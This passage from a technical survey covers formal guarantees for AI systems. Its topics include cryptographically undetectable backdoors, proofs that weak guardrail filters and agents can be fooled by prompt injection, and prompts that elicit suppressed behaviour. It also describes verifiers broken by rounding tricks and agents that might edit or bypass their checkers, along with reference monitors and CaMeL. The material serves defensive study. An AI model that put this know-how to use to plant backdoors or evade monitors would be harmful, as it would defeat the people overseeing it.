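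The theorem therefore limits how many true properties a fast verifier can prove, but the proofs it does produce are still valid if the verifier is sound. If a sound verifier proves that no change within a certain distance alters the answer for an input, no backdoor can alter that answer with a change within that distance. Slow, exhaustive verification is still possible for small networks.

Later work has both weakened and extended these results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that anyone can efficiently match or outdo the lattice-based backdoor without its key, so that backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power. The paper also constructs a backdoor for networks with many layers that does give the trainer special power. The trainer can change an input considerably while barely changing the output,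 which could help someone get a forbidden item past a detector. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from weights without a backdoor.

The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), another method covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that a more direct construction for transformers is not fully undetectable to an auditor who can read the weights.

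An attacker who can only corrupt training labels has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. If a model can learn to recognise a secret trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to get a detector for the trigger. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. When the trigger depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

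The proof assumes the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a real auditor may not have. It also does not cover attackers who change the weights directly or who optimise the poisoned inputs around the secret.

An auditor who cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model can try to control how the model is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. This suits a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise and chooses the method.

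*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost certainly right.

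The trick works because addition has a known structure that lets us replace one question with another. The same paper extends it to tasks whose correct answers are close to certain functions, such as linear or polynomial ones. Randomised smoothing can't replace the trick, because it queries the model only near the given input, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout that region. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the question of whether a request is lawful.

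### Filters that are weaker than the model

Guardrail classifiers are often smaller and need less compute than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that no such filter can work for every language model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see its weights, although the filter's makers may have tested the model beforehand. They also assume that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. Finally, they make the cryptographic assumption that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

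Under these premises, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues also prove a version in which the model and the attacker share a secret. In that version, the filter fails even with far more computing time, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

The theorem proves that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they build are contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a reasonable warning against trusting a weak filter completely, but it does not show that any particular product is vulnerable. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which broke 12 published defences,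 are more direct evidence about real systems.

A separate theorem limits filters that check a model's answers. For any language model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and some standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the models. The proof depends on a standard of harm that the filter cannot apply directly. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer.

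A program can check an answer against a rule such as "do not reveal any address on this list" by searching for the addresses, though it could miss a disguised one. The rule "do not give advice that will cause an unlawful loss" is much closer to the cases the theorem covers, because whether an answer breaks it depends on what happens later.

A developer can avoid the theorem about prompts by breaking one of its premises. If users may choose only from a short menu of requests, innocent prompts are no longer varied, and the filter can reject everything else. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model, but then someone has to make sure that the filter itself behaves. Ball and colleagues favour building judgement into the model, which avoids relying on an outside filter but doesn't prove that the model judges correctly.

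### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reach a related conclusion by considering what text means instead of how much computation is needed. They call a filter semantic if it judges what a text conveys, and syntactic if it looks for fixed patterns such as listed words. Some texts contain computer programs, so a semantic filter may have to decide what a program would do, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding that. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs and memory are limited.

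Their main theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. The filter must also treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden, since the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

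The last requirement is so strict that even a weather forecast is suspect, because someone could have agreed on a code in which it means something else. A filter that also sees the user's instructions can often tell that no such code is involved, although complicated instructions may be hard to interpret. Language models also make mistakes when they apply elaborate codes, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that can run programs may come close to meeting the assumption.

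Glukhov and colleagues describe another problem that also affects syntactic filters. A user can request harmless parts of a forbidden text in separate conversations, then put them together. A guarantee about each answer then holds but does not prevent the harm. Limiting who may use the system and recording their requests can help, which is why Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat the problem as one of computer security.

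A filter can still give a firm guarantee if it lets through only answers from a list that people have approved in advance, but the system then can't write anything new. The smallest such list has one fixed reply, such as "I am an AI system". With 1,000 approved answers, each reply carries only about 10 bits, roughly the information in two random letters, so even a user who has agreed on a secret code learns little from it.

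For agents, the missing information is often whether someone really authorised an action. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if an agent receives identical information in a legitimate case and in an attack, it cannot reliably both carry out the legitimate request and refuse the attack. If it acts on that information with probability q, it carries out the attack with probability q and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 100%, however intelligent the agent is.

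Despite the paper's title, the theorem is conditional. It applies only if two cases look the same to the agent, and it does not show that every deployment contains such a pair. If the agent can ask a trusted service whether the user approved the action, it can tell the two cases apart, and the theorem does not apply.

### Behaviour that training makes rare but not impossible

Training can make a forbidden behaviour very unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that some prompt will then bring it back. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

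P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. A prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋, much as evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, a prompt with this many sentences is enough:

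(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The number ε is the largest gap allowed between the model's average behaviour and the badness guaranteed for P₋. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making the bad component another billion times rarer adds only about four sentences. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is fewer than two for n = 1,000.

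Any distribution can be split into two components, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that P₋ stays bad on average after every possible prompt, including one that asks it to behave well. The two components must also remain distinguishable by at least β per sentence, on average, however long the text becomes. A model can give every forbidden sentence some tiny probability without containing a component like P₋.

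Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, to show an undesirable trait and compared it with the ordinary chat version. Prompts generated by the altered copy pushed the chat version into the same behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicts. An initial instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiments covered two traits, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They show that the mechanism can operate, but not that every model or forbidden behaviour fits the assumptions.

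The theorem also assumes that the prompt can be long enough, so Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. With the values they estimated, however, the limit would be a few sentences, which would make most products useless. They also conjecture that training a model on human feedback may lower α but raise β, making the behaviour rarer but increasing the effect of each sentence of a hostile prompt.

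The result concerns the model's own probabilities, with its weights fixed. It does not cover a system in which a separate program makes certain outputs or actions impossible. For example, if that program blocks every payment above €100 and the agent has no other way to pay, the chance of a larger payment is zero after any prompt.

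## The gap between the verified network and the running one

Most of the neural network proofs described so far treat the network as a formula in exact arithmetic. The deployed network is a program that rounds the result of almost every step, so a certificate that is correct for the formula can be wrong for the program. The certificate can also be wrong for the formula if the verifier has a bug, or irrelevant if the company runs a different model from the one it certified.

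### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps four significant decimal digits and adds 10,000, 1 and −10,000. Working from left to right, it gets 10,001, which needs five significant digits, so it rounds to 10,000. Subtracting 10,000 then leaves 0. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the answer is 1.

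Computers do the same in binary. In the 32-bit format that machine-learning libraries normally use, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, while the 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1.

A single neuron may add thousands of terms, and parallel hardware splits the sum into parts. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the system processes together, and can even vary between runs. The same weights can therefore give different outputs on different machines. The differences are usually tiny and change the answer only when two classes have almost equal scores. But according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. One remedy is to verify the code that runs the network, typically written in C, instead of the network's mathematical formula.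 ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail for this.

### Networks built to behave differently on different machines

A malicious supplier can make these differences large. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that rounding in some computing environments would trigger hidden misbehaviour. One altered network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when it received the digits in batches of ten but 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

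They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. A configuration failed if it certified any of the images as robust.

| What triggers the misbehaviour | Configurations that failed, of 10 | Did it appear in real runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 0 | In 5 of 8 environments |
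| Order of addition, harder | 6 | In 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 | In none of 8 |

The precision failures are the most worrying in practice, because a developer could easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit. The hardest network is a more theoretical concern, since its misbehaviour never appeared in the environments tested.

More accurate arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because these verifiers try to bound the exact formula's output and the misbehaviour exists only in the rounded version. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of addition in deployment and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which developers can put a firm limit on the rounding error.

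Other mismatches arise without an attacker. Developers usually train a network in one program and convert it to another format for verification, and the conversion can lose or change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image. The proof then applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework in the proof assistant Lean that uses a single definition of the network, including its number format, for both running and verifying it. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors, however, so users still have to trust that code.

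### Finding errors in verifiers

Rounding also makes it harder to tell when a verifier is wrong. VNN-COMP relies on counterexamples to expose false proofs, and earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool had proved the property as written and the other had refuted a version with slightly looser limits.

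The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of the software. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.5. If this reference run gives 1.52, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If it gives 1.49995, the counterexample falls short of violating the property, but by less than the tolerance of 0.0001. The tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof. The reference run is a floating-point computation, so a borderline case could still give a different result on another machine.

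The organisers' count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers.

| Tool | Instances settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v | 1,677 to 3,108 each | None listed |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
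| Agate | 254 | 955 |

A tool's error count can include mistakes other than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. A tool can also have a low error count without being sound. SobolBox reports a property as proved when sampling and optimisation find no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not sound. It still received credit for 204 "proved" answers and had only two errors counted against it.

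Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems designed to catch false proofs directly. They were prompted by a 2023 case in which the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a transformer benchmark on which no tool had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. For the new tests, they trained small networks to give a wrong answer at a chosen point and correct answers almost everywhere else, so that standard attacks would miss the flaw. Any tool that reports a proof for such an instance must have a bug.

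Tests with 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two tools made the same mistake because they share a software library. Its code for average pooling, which replaces small windows of values with their averages, was correct only if neighbouring windows didn't overlap. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore not always independent confirmation of a result. The library's developers fixed the bug, but the cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

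Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could pass by making the tool never answer "proved" on that benchmark. The original set avoids this problem by including ordinary instances as well. Even a perfect score would rule out only the kinds of bug that these small networks can expose.

### Proofs that a small program can check

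A verifier is a large program built for speed, and proving all of its code correct is usually impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier records the steps behind its result and a much simpler program checks them.

In the small network worked through earlier, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. To prove y ≤ 1.5, the verifier records that it split the problem into x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2. For the first case it lists three facts: y = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0. Together they give y ≤ 1, so no counterexample exists there, and the second case works the same way. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the additions are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the facts.

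For a real network, the proof is a tree with many such cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for Marabou. Its checker mostly goes through the tree and adds up multiples of equations. Some trees may be enormous, and a method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by deleting intermediate results that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

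Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, extend Marabou to write its proofs in a standard format, which a separate program, Carcara, can check without rounding. Running in parallel on four benchmarks, PICID reported 598 properties as proved, and Carcara confirmed the proofs of 527, or 88%. Of the other 71, PICID had settled 54 in preprocessing, which the written proofs don't cover, 12 had checks that ran out of time or memory, and five had proofs with gaps or errors. Isac and colleagues put the share of valid proofs above 99%, which matches these numbers only if it excludes the 66 properties without a completed check.

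The checking helped in one case where PICID reported a proof even though a counterexample existed. A gap in the written proof showed which part of the search might have gone wrong.

Producing detailed proofs limits PICID's speed and scale. PICID took about 10 minutes on average to prove an ACAS Xu property, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check the proof. The largest networks in these tests had 1,024 neurons, all ReLUs. PICID doesn't use the bound-propagation methods that let faster verifiers handle larger networks, because it is hard to write detailed proofs for them. NeuralSAT, which does use such methods, settled all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while PICID settled 155. But NeuralSAT's own checker, which relies on floating-point arithmetic, confirmed only 58 of its 135 proofs.

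Users then have to trust the checker. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, and Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for this kind of proof, which works only for small networks. AI may make verified checkers easier to build. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write checkers for general-purpose logic solvers and prove them correct, while a human reviewed only the specifications. In the process, Philipp found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used z3. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require every tool to supply checkable proofs. Even a perfectly checked proof would concern only the formula, so it would not detect the networks that Szász and colleagues built.

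### Showing which model produced an answer

Someone who uses a model over the internet can't see its weights. A company could certify one model and run another, perhaps because the certified one is slower or less accurate.

A cryptographic proof of inference can rule out that a company has swapped the verified model for another. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that running those weights on the user's input gives that answer. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor could attach a safety certificate to the same commitment, and users could then check that each answer comes from the certified model.

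These proofs take far more computation than producing the answer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkGPT proves a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. More general systems are slower. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds for GPT-2, down from 3,601 for an earlier system on the same hardware, and 12 seconds to check the proof. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a 16-token input took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger one. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but these proofs all take far too long for an ordinary chat.

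zkGPT works with quantised numbers, meaning numbers stored with fewer digits, usually as integers. Exact integer addition gives the same result in any order. If a developer verified the integer version of a network and also ran it, the proof of inference would remove much of the uncertainty about rounding. If the developer verified the exact formula and proved inference for the integer version, the two guarantees would concern different networks.

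*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a faster scheme that checks only a sample of the computation. The server commits to the value of every neuron. The client picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the values of the neurons feeding into it. The client then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes the server milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with the zkLLM system. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

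The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The scheme is designed to catch a server that uses a substantially different model, and it did so every time in the experiments. A more careful cheat might falsify one value in a layer of 1,000 neurons and compute everything after it honestly. In a fully connected network, one random path would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the false value, and 1,000 independent checks would have about a 63% chance. That may deter a company that would face a heavy penalty if caught, but it doesn't protect a user for whom a single false answer is disastrous. The scheme is also not zero-knowledge, because it reveals some of the model's internal values.

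Anchuri and colleagues point out that proofs of inference could prevent "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on its customers. But the proofs show only which computation ran. If the committed model unlawfully refuses someone a loan because of their ethnicity, the company can still produce a valid proof that the model refused the loan. Whether the refusal was lawful depends on facts and legal standards that are not part of the computation.

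### What to check again after a change

A safety certificate covers one exact set of weights. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and quantisation both change the weights. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on x1 in the first neuron of the small network from 1 to 1.2. The highest possible y also rises from 1 to 1.2, so y ≤ 1.5 is still true, but the old certificate doesn't prove it. If the weight rises to 1.6 instead, the property is false.

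Developers may be able to reuse the old proof. It showed that y never exceeds 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. If a verifier can prove that the outputs of the old and new networks never differ by more than 0.5 in the region, the property still holds. But comparing two networks can be harder than verifying one, so this makes sense mainly for small changes.

| Change | Safety proof | Match between the formula and the running program | Proof of inference |
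|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Run the verifier again | Check again, because rounding errors depend on the weights | Publish a new commitment |
| Quantisation | Run the verifier again on the quantised network | Check again | Publish a new commitment |
| New chip, software library or batch size | Still valid for the formula | Check again | Keep the commitment if the weights and arithmetic are the same |
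| Discovery of a bug in the verifier | Run a corrected verifier, unless an independent checker has confirmed the proof | No new check | No change |
| New preparation of inputs, such as resizing images | Check that the proved region still describes the intended inputs | Check the new code | Include the new step in the proof |

The last kind of change is easy to miss because the network stays the same. If a software update switched ACAS Xu's distance measurement from feet to metres, the weights and certificate would be unchanged, but the proved ranges would no longer match the intended distances.

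## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions from outside the model

Developers have to renew a network's certificate whenever its weights change. They can avoid this by leaving the network unverified and instead verifying a small program that must approve every action before the AI agent takes it, such as a tool call that sends an email, queries a database or moves money. A proof about this checker holds whatever the model proposes.

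A short induction proves that every sequence of actions the agent carries out satisfies the specification φ. The empty sequence satisfies φ. After the agent has carried out a sequence h, the checker allows the model's next proposed action a only if h followed by a still satisfies φ.

This argument does not depend on the model. A jailbreak, an injected instruction or a hidden backdoor can change which actions the model proposes, but not which ones the checker allows. The set of attacks A therefore includes every prompt, web page and set of weights, far more than any proof about a network's inputs covers.

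Security researchers call such a checker a reference monitor, a term from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. It has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse completely. The rule must also refer only to things the checker can observe, such as the address on an email or the amount of a payment.

### Keeping every action inside the check

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a common arrangement for agents in the cloud. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway, which gives the agent its tools and enforces the rules on their use.

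AWS says on its security blog that the rules apply to the tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If a developer also gives the agent a database password and an open network connection, the agent can reach the database without going through the gateway. Large companies will have agents on several clouds and software platforms, and Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout doubts that the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), van der Hout adds that customers need their own ways to test the controls when one provider supplies both the infrastructure and the security.

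The checker also needs protection from the agent. A coding agent with permission to edit any file on a computer may be able to edit the checker's rules too, so the rules should be stored where the agent has no write permission.

An approved action can include other actions that the checker doesn't see. Developers often give agents skills, packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular task. If an agent runs a script called "format report", the checker observes one action, but the script might also upload the report to a website. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes verifying that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or connecting to a network. Because a script is an ordinary program, an analyser can examine it without running it and produce a list that includes every effect it could have. Metere treats the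 language model as an adversary that may request anything, and has the runtime reject requests for capabilities the skill hasn't declared.

Another step searches short sequences of requests for violations. Ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else give 11^8, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests, which a computer can search exhaustively. All of this assumes that the runtime intercepts every tool call.

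Metere's definition also counts requests that the runtime denies, so, read literally, it lets an adversarial model break the property just by requesting an undeclared capability. The runtime can instead guarantee that no undeclared capability takes effect. But a skill that declares both file reading and network access can still upload private files without exceeding its declared capabilities.

A checker can apply its rules correctly and still allow a dangerous action that the rules don't prohibit. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested a checker on an agent that worked with files in a controlled environment. The proof assistant Lean had to confirm that each action met certain conditions before the agent could carry it out. The checker blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%.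 The checker didn't block any legitimate but destructive actions, such as an authorised deletion. The unsafe actions it missed satisfied the written conditions, which lacked the clauses needed to exclude them.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a system step by step and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that violates a safety property does so by a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Whether a run breaks the rule must also depend on that run alone, because the monitor has no access to what the system would have done in a different run. Some safety properties still can't be enforced this way, because the monitor must be able to observe the forbidden step and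 prevent it.

An agent that handles a company's correspondence might be forbidden to send customer data outside the company. The agent breaks this rule when it sends a message, so a monitor can prevent the violation by blocking the message. Recognising customer data is difficult, however, because the model could translate it, encode it or spread it over several messages. A stricter rule avoids this problem by forbidding the agent to send anything outside the company once it has read a customer record. The monitor then only needs to remember whether the agent has read one, but the rule also stops the agent from emailing customers their own invoices.

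Blocking an agent's actions does not help enforce a duty to answer people's requests for their personal data within a month, a deadline that European law sets with some room for extension. A rule requiring only an eventual answer would be a liveness property, which requires that something good happen at some point. No finite period of silence violates such a rule, because the answer could still come. The one-month deadline makes the rule a safety property, since silence at the end of the month is a definite violation. But halting the agent cannot prevent that violation, because a halted agent sends no answer before the deadline.

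The company therefore needs a component that acts. A simple program could alert an employee after 20 days without an answer, although the guarantee would then depend on the employee. The program could also send a standard letter by itself, but that would not fulfil the request without the requested data, which the company wanted an agent to find.

A rule against treating two similar applicants differently is harder still to enforce, because it concerns more than one run. The record of an agent refusing someone a loan may show nothing wrong until it is compared with the record of another run, in which a similar applicant got the loan. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called such requirements hyperproperties in their paper of that name.

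A monitor could keep a log of past decisions and block any decision that differs from an earlier one in a like case. This would turn the rule into a safety property of the whole log. However, the monitor would catch unequal treatment only between people who actually applied, and it could force the agent to repeat an early mistake. Alternatively, the system could process each application twice, the second time with the applicant's ethnicity changed, and release the decision only if both results agree. This doubles the computation and can miss discrimination through names or addresses. In both designs, someone has to decide in advance which differences between applicants are relevant.

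### Shields that look ahead

Sometimes a monitor has to step in before a violation is near. Suppose a 100-litre water tank must not overflow, and its inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. While the valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres a second. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close, and the tank would overflow. The monitor therefore has to forbid opening the valve whenever the tank contains more than 94 litres.

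*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how to compute such limits automatically. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so it may try dangerous actions while it learns. The method treats safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It starts with the states that break the rule, then repeatedly adds every state from which the surroundings could force a violation whatever the controller does, until there are no more to add. A filter called a shield then allows only actions that keep the system within the remaining states. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions in advance, or replace a dangerous choice with a safe one.

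The guarantee holds for any learner, both during and after training. It holds even if the surroundings behave as badly as the mathematical model allows, but no worse. If water can actually enter at 3 litres a second, for example, the limit of 94 is too high. In the experiments, shields often sped up learning because the learner spent less time on failures.

The main difficulty is computing the shield. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one described by 100 has about 10^30. An agent that sends emails has no model this compact, since the effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next.

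### CaMeL

An agent that reads email is also open to prompt injection. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the steps.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program opens the notes, uses a second model to extract the address and the document's name, then fetches the document and sends it. The second model has no tools. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the notes.

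An attacker could still put a different address in the notes. The interpreter therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the email goes out, a security policy compares those labels with the recipient. If the recipient isn't allowed to read the document, the system blocks the email or asks the user.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who controls what the agent reads but does not control the user's request, the interpreter or the policies. It does not ensure that the extracted information is true, so instructions hidden in an email can still distort a summary the user asks for. Data can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. For example, if the program loads a public web page once for every name on a private list, the website's owner can learn the length of the list.

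Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and paying bills, with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks conflict with the design, such as doing whatever an email requests, because CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL also relies on people to write good policies and to read its requests for approval before agreeing to them.

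### AgentSpec and AWS Greenlight

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a more general rule language. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to run a command that would delete files outside its project folder, the system can stop the agent or ask the user. The system guarantees that the chosen response follows whenever the event occurs and the condition holds. The strength of this guarantee depends on the response, because one option is to have the language model reconsider its own action.

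The evaluation of AgentSpec mainly covered agents that make dangerous mistakes or follow risky requests, not attackers who adapt to the rules. AgentSpec prevented unsafe behaviour in more than 90% of cases with coding agents and eliminated all hazardous actions in tests of household agents. Its checks added only milliseconds. Rules generated by OpenAI's o1 model kept autonomous vehicles from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate, a category for studies that have clear methods but use curated benchmarks in few domains and lack independent replication.

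In December 2026, AWS introduced Greenlight, a commercial service for writing and enforcing such rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), the service denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from documents and logs that the customer selects. Before approving a new rule, customers can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight deploys approved rules outside the agent's control, in a gateway or an isolated environment called Strands Box, and blocks any tool call that breaks them.

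Greenlight also analyses the rules before deployment. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, it searches the possible combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists within the customer's model of the system. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that the analysis can also find permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

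Amazon's executives made strong claims at the launch. ITWeb reports Matt Garman's, the chief executive of AWS, but Shawn Bice, an Amazon vice president, told Computertrends about the limits.

| Amazon's public claim | Limit |
|---|---|
| Garman, in ITWeb: logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule | Bice, in Computertrends: the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer specified and modelled |
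| Garman, in ITWeb: there is no chance of misinterpretation | A language model drafts the rules, and Bice leaves it to people to resolve conflicts between them |
| Preethi C N, an AWS director, in Millward: 100% enforcement instead of 99.9% | Bice, in Computertrends: Greenlight is one tool among several, not a complete solution for AI safety |

The claim of 100% enforcement is reasonable if the rule is precise and the agent cannot bypass the checker. The claim about misinterpretation is unreasonable because the language model may translate a company's policy into the wrong rule, which the checker will then enforce every time.

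The enforcement is meant to hold even if an attacker controls everything the model reads and proposes, as long as the agent cannot change the rules or act outside the gateway or Strands Box. Support for multi-agent systems is only planned. ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* notes that the service is in preview and that AWS has not published prices. The launch coverage describes plans by customers such as Delta Air Lines but gives no measurements of the effect on attacks, delays or completed tasks.

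Bice gave the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A monitor can't guarantee this just by blocking actions. It can enforce the safety property that the agent never cancels a booking before confirming a new one. But if bad weather cancels the flight, the passenger is stranded unless someone finds another flight.

### When blocking unsafe actions leaves the task undone

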